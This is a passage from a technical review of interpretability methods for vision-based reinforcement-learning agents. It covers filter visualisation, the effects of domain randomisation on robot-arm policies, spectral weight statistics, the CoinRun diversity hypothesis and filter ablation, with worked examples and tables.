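The objection is weakest for the first layer, where a filter's weights and bias determine its response to every possible patch. Zimmermann and colleagues left the first convolutional layers out of their study of nine networks because researchers can inspect those filters directly.

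A synthetic image of a first-layer filter can still mislead if the procedure clamps pixel values, as Dai and colleagues' does. For example, suppose two filters each cover two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Filter A computes $0.9x_1 - 0.1x_2 + 0.1$, and filter B computes $0.1x_1 - 0.9x_2 + 0.9$.

| Patch | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Light, dark | 1 | 1 |
| Dark, light | 0 | 0 |
| Light, light | 0.9 | 0.1 |
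| Dark, dark | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Filters A and B have the same best patch, worst patch, and maximum and minimum activations, but A responds mostly to whether the left pixel is light and B to whether the right pixel is dark. They respond in opposite ways to uniform patches, which are common in simulators and games. With a fixed norm instead of clamping, the left pixel would stand out most in A's image and the right pixel in B's, as they would in a plot of the weights.

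There is tentative evidence that closeness to linearity helps in deeper layers too. For 84 units in GoogLeNet, Geirhos and colleagues measured how much the gradient changed direction at the start of the search. A linear unit's gradient would not change direction at all. People tended to predict a unit's responses better when the direction changed less (rank correlation −0.36). However, the researchers found no such relationship with the straightness of the whole search path.

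In the second layer of the robot network, each activation depends on 400 first-layer activations, from 25 positions in each of 16 channels. As long as the same set of these 400 is above zero, the second-layer filter's weighted sum is a linear function of the pixels. If a synthetic image switches on a different set than real frames do, it reflects a linear function that the filter rarely or never applies in use. Researchers could run a small version of Geirhos and colleagues' check without class labels by counting how many of the 400 are in the same state, on or off, in the synthetic patch and the strongest real patches.

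Researchers could also compare the filter's activation on its synthetic image with its highest activation on recorded frames. If the two are similar, the image at least keeps the filter within its normal range. If the synthetic activation is four times as high, as in the face region, the image may push the filter outside that range. For Atari agents, the collection by Such and colleagues already includes the recordings and activations needed for this comparison.

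The objection may in one respect apply more strongly to policy networks than to image classifiers. GoogLeNet learned from more than a million varied photographs, while a robot agent trained with ordinary visuals sees the same few objects in the same colours throughout training. Far more of the images that gradient ascent can produce are therefore unfamiliar to the agent. Its responses to unfamiliar images matter if it will work outside the simulator, but an image optimised to excite one filter is a poor substitute for an image of a real kitchen or workshop. Changing the lighting, colours or camera position in the simulator tests those responses more directly.

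## How domain randomisation changes the filters

Dai and colleagues changed only the visuals between their randomised and ordinary agents, so differences between the two groups' filters should come from the randomisation or from chance differences between training runs. They looked for such differences in activation maximisation images and weight statistics.

### Images with and without randomised visuals

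Agents trained with ordinary visuals have simpler, more colourful images in both convolutional layers. Many of the Fetch's second-layer images are red, the colour of the target. In agents trained with randomised visuals, the first-layer images have higher contrast and look more like edge detectors. Their second layers contain the red patches with blue-green surrounds, and the Fetch's also contain red and blue bands with a clear direction. The two groups differ less for the Jaco, whose agents developed structured filters even without randomisation.

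The difference between the two simulators suggests why domain randomisation might replace filters for plain red with filters for red on blue-green. Suppose a filter covers nine positions, each with a redness of 1 if it is red and 0 if it is grey. A summing filter adds all nine values. A centre-surround filter subtracts the average of the other eight values from the central one. If a red ball fills the central position on a grey table, both filters give 1. If the table is red and there is no ball, the summing filter gives 9 and the centre-surround filter gives 0. The summing filter works well in the ordinary simulator because the table there is never red. The randomised simulator can turn any surface red, so an agent that relied on the summing filter would often reach for the wrong thing.

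All the images come from the best of the five agents in each condition, so some of the differences may be due to chance variation between training runs. In *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations*, He, Williams and Harvey (2026) measured this kind of variation in image classifiers. They added patches of random noise of varying size and strength to the training images, repeated the training with three random seeds, and compared the networks' activations on unaltered images. Weak noise changed the activations about as much as a new seed did, and strong noise changed them more. Recolouring a whole scene at every timestep is a strong alteration, so its effect may well exceed the differences between seeds, but one picture per condition is not enough to confirm this.

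Picturing the best agent can also make the group seem better than it is. The pictured Jaco agent trained with randomised visuals and no proprioception reached about 80 per cent of the targets when tested with ordinary visuals, whereas the five agents trained that way averaged 65 per cent. Several first-layer filters in the randomised Jaco agent with proprioception looked dead, which is an exception to the trend towards edge-like images.

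### Measuring the size and spatial order of the weights

The statistics avoid the problem of choosing one agent because Dai and colleagues calculated them for all 40 networks. They treated each filter as a set of two-dimensional grids of weights, one grid for each input channel. The $\ell_1$-norm measures a grid's size by adding up its weights without their signs:

$$\|W\|_1 = \sum_{m,n} |W(m,n)|$$

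Training starts from small random weights, so a large norm is a sign that training has changed a grid considerably.

Power spectral entropy measures how evenly a grid's pattern is spread over spatial frequencies. The calculation first subtracts the grid's average weight $\bar W$ from every weight. A discrete Fourier transform then expresses what remains as a sum of waves:

$$\hat W(u,v) = \sum_{m=0}^{M-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} \left(W(m,n)-\bar W\right) e^{-2\pi i\,(um/M + vn/N)}$$

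The grid has $M$ rows and $N$ columns, and $u$ and $v$ count how many cycles each wave completes down and across it. The squared size of $\hat W(u,v)$ is the power at that frequency. Dividing by the total power gives shares $p(u,v)$ that add up to 1, and the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{u,v} p(u,v)\,\log p(u,v)$$

In a 4-by-4 grid whose columns contain +1, +1, −1 and −1, the power along each row at frequencies 0, 1, 2 and 3 is 0, 8, 0 and 8. Frequency 3 is the mirror image of frequency 1, so the two are halves of the same wave. Each has half the power, which gives an entropy of log 2, or 0.69. A checkerboard of +1 and −1 is also a single wave, but all its power is at one frequency, so its entropy is 0.

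A 4-by-4 grid with one non-zero weight contains all 16 frequencies in equal amounts. Subtracting the average removes frequency zero and leaves 15 equal shares, so the entropy is log 15, or 2.71, the highest value a grid of this size can have.

| 4-by-4 grid | $\ell_1$-norm | Power spectral entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard of +1 and −1 | 16 | 0 |
| Columns of +1, +1, −1, −1 | 16 | 0.69 |
| The same columns with every weight doubled | 32 | 0.69 |
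| One column of +1, all other weights 0 | 4 | 1.10 |
| Independent random weights (standard normal), on average | 12.8 | 2.29 |
| One weight of +1, all others 0 | 1 | 2.71 |

The dot is as simple as a pattern can be, but it scores even higher than typical random weights, whose power is uneven in any one grid. Dai and colleagues acknowledged that the measure misses strongly localised features. Such filters occur in practice. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) describes a small network trained to withstand deliberate changes to its input, where each pixel could change only by a limited amount. Many of its 5-by-5 filters had only one non-zero weight. Networks trained against two other kinds of change had no such filters.

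Spectral entropy also ignores a grid's average weight, which makes a filter respond to a plain area of colour. If the weights in a grid are nearly equal, subtracting the average leaves only small irregularities, and the entropy describes those. Yet the average can be a large part of what a network learns. In *The Mechanics of CNN Filtering with Rectification* (2025), the 3-by-3 filters of two trained image classifiers had most of their energy in the constant component and in simple gradients from one side to the other. Before training, the energy was spread evenly. A network that replaced plain-colour detectors with edge detectors would therefore lower its entropy, even if the colour detectors had been perfectly orderly. This may be part of what happened in the robot agents, since the filters trained without randomisation looked simple and colourful, not random.

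### Differences across the 40 networks

Dai and colleagues compared the 20 randomised networks with the 20 ordinary ones using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Its statistic, $D$, is the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative distributions and ranges from 0 to 1. A $D$ of 0.251 for entropy means that the share of grids with entropy below some cut-off differs by 25.1 percentage points between the groups.

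| Measure | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$-norm | $D$ = 0.072, $p$ = 0.014 | $D$ = 0.285, $p$ close to 0 |
| Power spectral entropy | $D$ = 0.251, $p$ = 5.7 × 10⁻²⁷ | $D$ = 0.044, $p$ = 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ |

Randomisation shifted the second layer's norms upwards and both layers' entropies downwards. The large effects are on entropy in the first layer and on norms in the second. The second-layer entropy result has a minute $p$-value, but the difference itself is small. It is significant because the second layer contains so many grids. With 16 filters for three colours in the first layer, and 32 filters for 16 channels in the second, each network has 48 first-layer grids and 512 second-layer ones. Twenty networks then have 960 and 10,240. For two groups of $n$ grids each, a good approximation is

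$$p \approx 2e^{-nD^2}$$

With $D$ at 0.044 and $n$ at 10,240, the p-value is about 5 × 10⁻⁹, close to the reported figure. The same difference among 960 grids would give a p-value of 0.31, which is not significant.

These calculations also assume that every grid is an independent observation, but grids within one network formed together in the same training run, each adapting to what the others were already doing. If all the grids in a network carried the same information, there would be only 20 observations per group, and even a $D$ of 0.251 could easily arise by chance. The effective number of observations lies somewhere between 20 and the total number of grids in each group. Comparing one average per network, 20 against 20, would be a safer test. The researchers also examined several statistics in every layer, found no consistent trend across layers, and reported the measures that seemed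 most meaningful. The $p$-value of 0.014 for first-layer norms is therefore weak evidence, while the two large differences are more credible.

The first-layer entropy result agrees with the images and extends the finding beyond the best agents. The second-layer norm result does not appear in the images, because doubling a filter's weights and bias doubles its activations but does not change the image that maximises them.

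The small entropy difference in the second layer also does not rule out a larger change in what those filters detect. Entropy is calculated for each grid separately, but a second-layer filter can build a pattern by combining channels. The hypothetical filter for red objects in an earlier example has one non-zero weight in each of two grids, one for the left-side channel and one for the right-side channel. Each grid is a sharp dot with an entropy of log 24, or 3.18, the maximum for 5-by-5 weights, although the filter as a whole is highly organised.

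The norms may be larger because randomised agents keep learning for longer. Dai and colleagues tested this by resetting one layer at a time to its weights from earlier in training. Randomised agents continued to perform badly with weights from later points in training than ordinary agents did, so their layers were still changing in ways that affected performance.

The increase in spatial order is harder to explain, but *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (Torralba and Weiss, 2026) suggests a partial explanation. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image and different outputs for different images. Torralba and Weiss proved that, for some common alterations, a network whose first-layer filters are waves can achieve the best possible result, because the power at each frequency is a stable description of an image. Shifting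 the image (with pixels that leave one side returning on the other) does not change this power. Changing the brightness affects only frequency zero, and changing the contrast scales the power at all other frequencies equally, which the network can correct for. Networks that they trained in the ordinary way also learned such filters, from photographs and from images of noise, so the order seems to come more from the alterations than from the images' content.

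A wave that completes a whole number of cycles has a spectral entropy of at most 0.69, so this kind of training would produce very low values. The theory does not transfer directly to the robots, because PPO's objective does not explicitly require similar outputs for differently coloured versions of a scene, and the networks in the theory average each channel over the whole image, which discards the target's position. Still, the theory shows that variation in training images can favour regular filters even when the variation itself is irregular.

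### Whether the changed filters make agents more robust

Dai and colleagues tested every agent under conditions absent from its training. They added a yellow ball the same size as the red target, added a red cube the same width as the target, or dimmed the main light. The table shows the average percentage of targets reached by the five agents in each condition.

| Robot | Training visuals | Proprioception | Default scene | Yellow ball | Red cube | Dim light |
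|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | Ordinary | No | 100 | 99.3 | 77.5 | 46.7 |
| Fetch | Ordinary | Yes | 100 | 87.5 | 24.3 | 32.5 |
| Fetch | Randomised | No | 98.3 | 97.0 | 91.3 | 89.3 |
| Fetch | Randomised | Yes | 99.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| Jaco | Ordinary | No | 99.5 | 28.1 | 27.4 | 87.4 |
| Jaco | Ordinary | Yes | 99.5 | 45.1 | 25.8 | 58.7 |
| Jaco | Randomised | No | 65.0 | 64.0 | 63.6 | 47.3 |
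| Jaco | Randomised | Yes | 99.1 | 98.7 | 97.0 | 44.2 |

The ordinary agents' failures fit a system that looks mainly for red. In an RGB image, yellow contains as much red as the target does. The yellow ball cut the ordinary Jaco agents' success to less than half, while a blue ball, which contains no red, left it at 72.0 per cent without proprioception and 91.4 per cent with it. The red cube caused large losses in three of the four groups trained with ordinary visuals, the exception being the Fetch without proprioception. Dai and colleagues suggest that this agent had to find its own arm by sight and so developed better vision, including some ability to tell shapes apart.

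The randomised agents' resistance to the cube is more surprising, because their filter images do not predict it. A filter that responds to a small red patch with no red around it should respond about as strongly to a cube as to a ball. The results differed in a follow-up test, which used the best agent from each condition and averaged results over nine cube positions. The randomised Fetch agents now reached 50 and 49 per cent of the targets, against 44 and 35 per cent for the ordinary ones. The randomised Jaco agents reached 41 and 46 per cent, against 18 and 20 per cent.

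Dai and colleagues take the small spread of these results as evidence that the cube's position matters little. But the averages are far below those in the main test, where the randomised Fetch agents scored above 90 per cent, and the researchers do not explain the gap. The cube's original position may have been an easy one. If the follow-up figures are more representative, the randomised agents often confuse cubes with balls, as their filter images suggest, and randomisation gives the Fetch only a modest advantage on this test.

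Randomisation doesn't protect agents against every visual change. In dim light it helped the Fetch a great deal, but both randomised Jaco groups did worse than their counterparts trained without it. The simulator had varied the colours and textures of surfaces but never the light on the target. The randomised Jaco groups also did worse when the camera was moved by 20 centimetres, succeeding 14 and 36 per cent of the time, compared with about 40 per cent for ordinary agents.

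The randomised Jaco agents without proprioception struggled in the default scene, which Dai and colleagues describe as overfitting to the randomised visuals. Rapid flicker during training does not explain the problem, because agents whose visuals changed only between episodes had it too. One possible cause is that random textures make the arm stand out from the background, whereas the default colours give an agent fewer cues for locating an arm that looks uniform. The agents with proprioception did not need these cues and reached 99.1 per cent.

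The activations give more direct evidence that the filters themselves became less sensitive to irrelevant changes. Dai and colleagues recorded activations under the various test conditions and calculated an entanglement score, which is higher when activations from different conditions lie close together. In the first convolutional layer, ordinary agents scored between 0.11 and 0.14, and randomised agents between 0.23 and 0.65. In the second, ordinary agents scored between 0.08 and 0.30, and randomised agents between 0.37 and 0.56. The researchers concluded that randomisation makes agents largely insensitive to irrelevant visual changes, instead of teaching them a separate strategy for each appearance.

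*Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) suggests that agents can remain quite sensitive to colour after domain randomisation. Its agents learned to balance a pole in front of backgrounds of different colours. An agent trained with randomised colours still had clearly different activations in its last hidden layer for pink and green backgrounds, given the same pole states. The standard deviation of its value estimates across colours was 6.2, compared with 10.1 for an ordinary agent, and an additional training term reduced it further to 3.7.

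Some of the robot agents' robustness also comes from the recurrent layer above the convolutional filters. When Dai and colleagues fixed the LSTM's hidden state at its average value, the performance of the randomised Fetch agents without proprioception fell from 98 to 66 per cent, while that of their non-randomised counterparts fell by about one percentage point. An agent can use memory to keep track of a target or its own arm while the colours around them change, and filter visualisations would not show this.

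Because randomised agents have more spatial order in their filters, Dai and colleagues propose rewarding that order directly during training when randomisation is impractical. Research on image classifiers gives this idea mixed support. *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022) compared 71 classifiers trained to withstand deliberate image changes with ordinary classifiers of the same designs. Some of the largest differences were in the first layer, where robustness training consistently produced filters that can partially remove the changes.

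A network can also become more robust without a measurable change in its first layer. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) trained image classifiers to copy the predictions of a network that had learned from event cameras, which record only changes in brightness. A classifier trained only on these predictions developed much smoother first-layer filters. Another used them for only part of its training signal, and its filter statistics stayed close to those of an ordinary classifier, but it relied more on shape and less on colour. Removing colour from the test images lowered its accuracy from 69.7 to 64.6 per cent, and the ordinary classifier's from 73.9 to 62.4 per cent. Smoother filters might still help a policy network, but this result is a reason to test the idea before treating spatial order as the cause of robustness.

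### The diversity hypothesis

*Understanding RL Vision* varied the layout of CoinRun levels instead of colours, and used the results to propose a more general "diversity hypothesis": interpretable features tend to form at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, the training data are varied enough at that level.

The argument for the "only if" part is that an agent trained with little variety can succeed by memorising details, which need not correspond to anything a person would recognise. The researchers expect the "if" part to hold often, but not always. Variety makes general features more useful than memorised ones, but the network will develop them only if they also matter for the task.

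CoinRun seems at first to fit the hypothesis well. The game rearranges objects from level to level but has few visual patterns and simple rules of movement. The researchers could interpret the layer that detects objects better than the layers before and after it.

To test the idea, they trained agents on fixed sets of levels, two agents for each set size, and measured how often each agent completed levels it had not trained on. Two researchers also rated eight features of each agent on whether the feature consistently picked out the same kind of object and whether its effect on the value estimate made sense. The figures below are averages over both agents, and the ratings are also averaged over both researchers.

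| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features rated interpretable | Range of the four ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% | 70–96% |

Every agent completed more than 99 per cent of its training levels, so those trained on few levels had learned those levels without learning the game in general. An agent trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how many timesteps remained in each one, using irrelevant background objects as markers.

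Both measures rise steeply between 1,000 and 10,000 levels, as the hypothesis predicts. From 100 to 1,000 levels, however, success on unseen levels improves by 11 percentage points while the ratings, if anything, fall. Agents can evidently start to generalise before people can interpret their features. The low ratings are very noisy. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5 per cent of the features interpretable and the other 8.75 per cent.

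The researchers acknowledged flaws in this test. They rated the features without being told the number of levels, but could sometimes guess it, because an agent that has memorised its levels has an unusually smooth value estimate. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which may have exaggerated the trend. They regard the figures as illustrative and the hypothesis as far from proven.

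Attempts to add low-level variety are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis that a lack of visual variety caused the clouds of colour produced by activation maximisation. The images did not improve when the researchers added randomly generated sprites or noise, whether the noise was independent for each pixel or correlated between neighbouring pixels. A brief attempt at training against deliberate image changes did not help either. They suggested that variety may need to be judged by what the task requires.

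Dai and colleagues' experiment partially tests the same idea, although they did not design it to. Their simulator varied colours and textures, which are low-level properties, and spatial order increased most clearly in the first layer, as the diversity hypothesis predicts. The randomisation also changed what the task required. The target stayed red while any other surface could become red, so simple colour detection stopped working. New sprites in CoinRun may not have blocked the agent's shortcuts as effectively, which could explain why low-level variety changed the images in one study and not in the other.

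The two studies measured different things. The CoinRun study rated whether people could interpret a feature, while Dai and colleagues described images and measured the regularity of the weights. A regular filter can be uninterpretable, and some second-layer filters in the randomised Jaco agent with proprioception responded to no recognisable pattern. The robot study is stronger evidence that training variety changes filters, because it has five agents per condition and measures that need no human judgement. Only the CoinRun study can show a trend, because it tested several degrees of variety. It varied both layout and appearance but reported interpretability ratings only for the layout experiment. Rating features at several levels of abstraction under each kind of variety would test more directly whether each kind affects features at the corresponding level.

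### Randomisation studies of 2025 and 2026

Recent robotics research uses randomised visuals far more widely, but nobody appears to have replicated the filter comparison. Researchers now mostly report how much each kind of randomisation improves success. In *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025), door-opening humanoid robots trained without visual randomisation succeeded only 5 to 20 per cent of the time on unfamiliar visuals. Photorealistic materials worked better than the solid colours used in earlier studies. These materials contain fine texture that solid colours lack, so a policy trained on them could learn different filters from those in the 2022 robot study, which used simpler colours, textures and gradients.

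The most useful kind of variation depends on the test. In *VLK* (2026), a humanoid robot walked through a simulated laboratory with altered lighting and camera settings. It succeeded 41 per cent of the time without randomisation, 48 per cent with randomised cameras, 87 per cent with randomised lighting and 90 per cent with both. By contrast, in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026), randomising the camera's position and the table's height helped robot arms more than randomising backgrounds, lighting and distracting objects. This is consistent with the results for Dai and colleagues' agents, which trained with a fixed camera and performed badly when it moved.

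These two kinds of randomisation probably affect different parts of a network. New colours and lighting change the values that a filter receives, so they directly affect how its weights are trained. Moving a camera sideways mostly changes where patterns appear in the frame, so the later layers have to adapt most. Randomising cameras could therefore greatly improve a policy while leaving the first-layer images almost unchanged.

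Researchers who look inside randomised policies now often examine which pixels influence an action. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this information to decide what to randomise. They first trained a small robot car's policy with ordinary domain randomisation and then froze it. For each simulated frame, they calculated how much each pixel contributed to this policy's wheel commands. They then trained a second policy on altered frames, with stronger alterations where the pixels had mattered less.

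The alterations changed the strengths of the frame's spatial frequencies, which affect brightness, colour and texture. They kept the phases, which determine how those frequencies line up, and so preserved the edges of lanes and obstacles. The second policy drove further than one trained with random visual changes, both in simulation and on a real car, particularly on unfamiliar routes with cluttered backgrounds.

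Maps of influential pixels need checking against behaviour as much as filter images do. Dai and colleagues made similar maps by covering parts of the frame and recording how the outputs changed. Of the two randomised Fetch agents they mapped, only the one with proprioception seemed to react to the red cube. Yet in the main test, agents with proprioception lost less performance than those without it when the cube was present.

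## Testing a filter's importance by ablation

A filter image can show what excites a filter, but not whether the agent relies on it. Ablation tests the second point.

### Disabling one filter at a time

Dai and colleagues tested the convolutional filters of their robot-arm agents as follows:

1. Run the unchanged agent on a fixed set of targets and record the share it reaches. This is the baseline.
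2. Choose one filter and set its channel to zero at every position in every frame.
3. Run the agent on the same targets and record the share it reaches now.
4. Subtract this share from the baseline.
5. Restore the filter and repeat steps 2 to 4 with the next one.

If an agent normally reaches 100 of 125 targets but only 90 without a certain filter, the filter's effect is the drop in success rate from 80 to 72 per cent, or 8 percentage points. The agent gets no further training after the filter is removed, so the other filters cannot adapt. Retraining would instead test whether a network could do the task without that filter.

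Fixed targets prevent an agent from scoring lower just because it got harder ones. During tests, the agent always takes its most probable action instead of sampling one, which removes another source of randomness.

Dai and colleagues used the best of the five agents from each of their eight training conditions. They tested the Fetch on all 80 of its targets and the Jaco on 125 of its 250, all in one plane. They ran every test twice, once in the simulator's default scene and once with random noise added to the image, which roboticists often do to imitate an imperfect sensor. Each network has 48 filters, so there were 768 tests of ablated agents and almost 79,000 attempts to reach a target.

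### Choosing a replacement value

The layers above a disabled filter still need an input, so the researcher has to put something in its place. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, describe three common choices. If $A(x)$ is the channel's output for frame $x$, they are

$$A(x) \to 0, \qquad A(x) \to \mathbb{E}[A(X)], \qquad A(x) \to A(X')$$

Zero ablation replaces the filter's output channel with zeros, mean ablation with the channel's average over many recorded frames, and resample ablation with the channel's output for another frame $X'$, picked at random. None of these replacements contains information about the current frame, but they can affect the agent quite differently.

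The table shows two imaginary channels. One always outputs 5. The other outputs 0 when the target is on the left and 10 when it is on the right. The target is on each side equally often.

| Channel | Normal output | Zero | Mean | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant channel | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Direction channel, target on the left | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 or 10 |
| Direction channel, target on the right | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 or 10 |

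The constant channel carries no information, but a unit in the next layer may still depend on it. For example, the unit could add the constant channel to a second filter's activation, which ranges from 0 to 4, then subtract 5, the channel's constant value, and apply a ReLU. Its output normally equals the second filter's activation. Setting the constant channel to zero makes the sum at most −1, so the unit always outputs zero and the agent may fail. Mean and resample ablation change nothing, which is correct for a channel that carries no information.

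Setting the direction channel to zero makes every target appear to be on the left, while resampling its values puts the target on a random side. In both cases the agent would still choose the correct side about half the time. The mean of 5 never occurs in normal operation, so its effect depends on how the next layer responds to it.

Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which ablation can harm performance. Deletion removes information that the network needs. Spoofing inserts a value that makes the network treat the input as a different one, or that conflicts with the rest of its activations. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that does the least damage:

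$$a^* = \underset{a}{\arg\min}\ \mathbb{E}_X\left[\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X,a),\, M(X)\big)\right]$$

Here $M(X)$ is the network's normal output, $M_A(X,a)$ is its output with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between the two. Since $a^*$ contains no information about the input, any additional damage from a different replacement must come from spoofing.

They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences that it had to complete with the right person's name. For the median component, the best constant did 11 per cent as much damage as zero, 33 per cent as much as the mean and 18 per cent as much as a resampled value. Most of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation therefore came from using zero as the replacement value.

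Other work on language models also gives reason for caution about zero ablation. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) notes that zero can be a highly unusual value inside a network, so it can act as a strong signal. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that preserving good performance required keeping more of the network with zero ablation than with mean ablation.

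Zero is often a less unusual output for a convolutional filter followed by a ReLU. A filter that responds only to the target, for example, already outputs zero over most of the frame. But a filter that responds to the table, or has a large positive bias, may be active almost everywhere, and zeroing it resembles zeroing the constant channel. A researcher can tell these cases apart by recording the filter's activations. Mean ablation also requires a choice between one average for the whole channel and a separate average for each position. Separate averages preserve traces of anything that stays in one place, such as the robot's base.

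Dai and colleagues set their filters to zero but froze the LSTM at average values. A network may use the LSTM's hidden state as a constant offset. Setting the state to zero would remove this offset as well as the memory, so a drop in success could come from losing either one.

The same argument applies to any filter that is active in most frames. Dai and colleagues don't report any ablations that replace a filter's output with its average value, so some of the drops they measured may be partly due to spoofing.

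### Results for the robot arms

Removing a single filter barely affected the Fetch agents, but the effect on the Jaco agents varied from filter to filter. Dai and colleagues suggest this is because the Jaco's task is harder, both in what the agent must extract from the image and in how it controls the arm.

The 10-centimetre margin for success may also hide damage to the Fetch agents, because an agent can misjudge the target's position by several centimetres and still succeed. A gripper that always went to the middle of the Fetch's 21-by-31-centimetre target area would be close enough to about half the possible target positions, compared with about a fifth in a 40-by-40-centimetre plane like the Jaco's. Measuring the change in the network's outputs, which Dai and colleagues mention as an alternative, would reveal smaller effects.

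The effects of removing a filter varied more in the first layer than in the second. A few first-layer filters, including one whose synthetic image was almost black, were very important, but most mattered little. Dai and colleagues connect this with the greater variety of the first layer's filter images. The layers' sizes may also contribute, because each filter makes up twice as large a share of the first layer, which has 16 filters, as of the second, which has 32.

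Some ablations improved performance, but only when an agent was already doing poorly in conditions it had not trained under. Most cases involved noisy images. The paper attributes the effect in the default scene to the Fetch agent trained with randomised visuals and without proprioception. This is probably an error for the Jaco agent trained in the same way, since that is the one with a low baseline there.

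A filter that is useful in familiar conditions can be harmful in unfamiliar ones. For example, the hypothetical 8-by-8 filter with weights of 1 for red and −0.5 for green and blue outputs 64 over pure red and 0 over grey. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to every colour value makes the weighted sum over grey vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 2.4. The ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so the average output is about 1. Over a grey frame with 225 positions, these outputs add up to about 220, more than three times the response to one patch of pure red. If the next layer adds up outputs from many positions, the agent may do better on noisy frames without this filter.

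Chance could explain some of the improvements in the noisy tests. If an agent has a 50 per cent chance of reaching each of 125 targets, its measured success rate has a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points between runs. Among 32 ablations that make no difference, the best result would typically be about 9 points above the agent's true success rate. Repeating the baseline test several times with new noise would show how large an improvement chance alone is likely to produce.

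Dai and colleagues expected domain randomisation to make filters more redundant, so that removing any one of them would matter less. In the noisy tests, randomised agents had higher baselines, but their performance was no more stable when filters were removed. This is not strong evidence against redundancy, because removing filters barely affected the Fetch agents with or without randomisation, which left little room for a difference. The comparison therefore depends mainly on four Jaco networks, one for each training condition.

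### Backup filters and indispensable filters

An agent may use a filter even if ablating it causes only a small drop, because another filter may do the same job. A large drop shows that the agent depends on the filter's output, but not what the filter detects. Two imaginary agents illustrate both problems. Each has two filters, A and B, and has to move its gripper to a red ball.

In the first agent, filters A and B both respond to the ball. The agent adds their activations at every position and moves towards the position with the highest total. With both filters working, the total is 2 at the ball and 0 elsewhere. Removing either filter lowers the total at the ball to 1, which is still the highest.

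In the second agent, filter A responds to the ball and filter B to the gripper. The agent calculates its movement from the difference between the two positions, so it needs both filters.

| Disabled filters | Both filters detect the ball | A detects the ball, B detects the gripper |
|---|---|---|
| None | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| A | Succeeds | Fails |
| B | Succeeds | Fails |
| A and B | Fails | Fails |

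Testing one filter at a time would suggest that the first agent uses neither filter. For the second agent, it would give two identical drops, although one filter detects the target and the other detects part of the robot.

Disabling filters in pairs would reveal the backup in the first agent. Dai and colleagues point out that such tests quickly come to require a lot of computation. One of their networks has 1,128 possible pairs of filters and 17,296 possible groups of three. Researchers can reduce the number of tests by disabling only filters that look alike or tend to be active together, but they may then miss a backup that works differently.

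Removing any group of filters also leaves the network with less capacity. To allow for this, Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compare each ablation with the removal of an equally large random group of the same kinds of component. They define the necessity of a group as

$$\frac{\text{accuracy without the random group} - \text{accuracy without the chosen group}}{\text{accuracy of the unchanged network}}$$

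If accuracy is 80 per cent normally, 70 per cent without a random group of filters and 30 per cent without the chosen group, the necessity is 0.5.

A group can have high necessity for a task without being specific to it. Li and Subramani studied five language models on six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions. For each task, they selected the large components that seemed most important and set them to zero. On average, this lowered accuracy on the task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the components selected for another task. With a second selection method, the difference was 5.4 points. The selected groups shared many components, so much of the damage was general. When they selected individual neurons instead, the damage was much more specific to the task.

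A policy network needs a similar comparison. Dai and colleagues measured only the share of targets reached, which cannot distinguish an agent that can no longer locate the ball from one that can no longer locate its own arm. Measuring different abilities separately would help, and this is possible in CoinRun because an agent can fail in several ways.

### Blinding an agent to buzzsaws

The CoinRun researchers edited their agent to remove its response to one kind of object at a time. They did this by removing one of the patterns that matrix factorisation had found in the third convolutional layer. Each pattern is a list of 32 numbers, $v$, with one number per channel. Removing it from the activations $a$ at one position gives

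$$a' = a - \frac{v \cdot a}{\|v\|^2}\, v$$

In the earlier three-channel example, the coin pattern is $v = (2, 1, 0)$, and a coin beside a buzzsaw gives the activations $a = (2, 1, 3)$. The dot product $v \cdot a$ and $\|v\|^2$ are both 5, so the formula subtracts $v$ once. This leaves $(0, 0, 3)$, the response to the buzzsaw alone.

The researchers built this subtraction into the weights of the next layer, so they did not have to intervene while the agent played. Because most patterns consisted almost entirely of one channel, the edit was close to zeroing the next layer's weights for that channel, and therefore to zeroing a single filter.

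They made one agent less sensitive to buzzsaws and another less sensitive to enemies moving left. They then tested each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what the character hit when it failed. For comparison, they ran the original agent in a version of the game with invisible buzzsaws. The table shows the percentage of levels lost to each cause.

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
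|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw pattern removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy pattern removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

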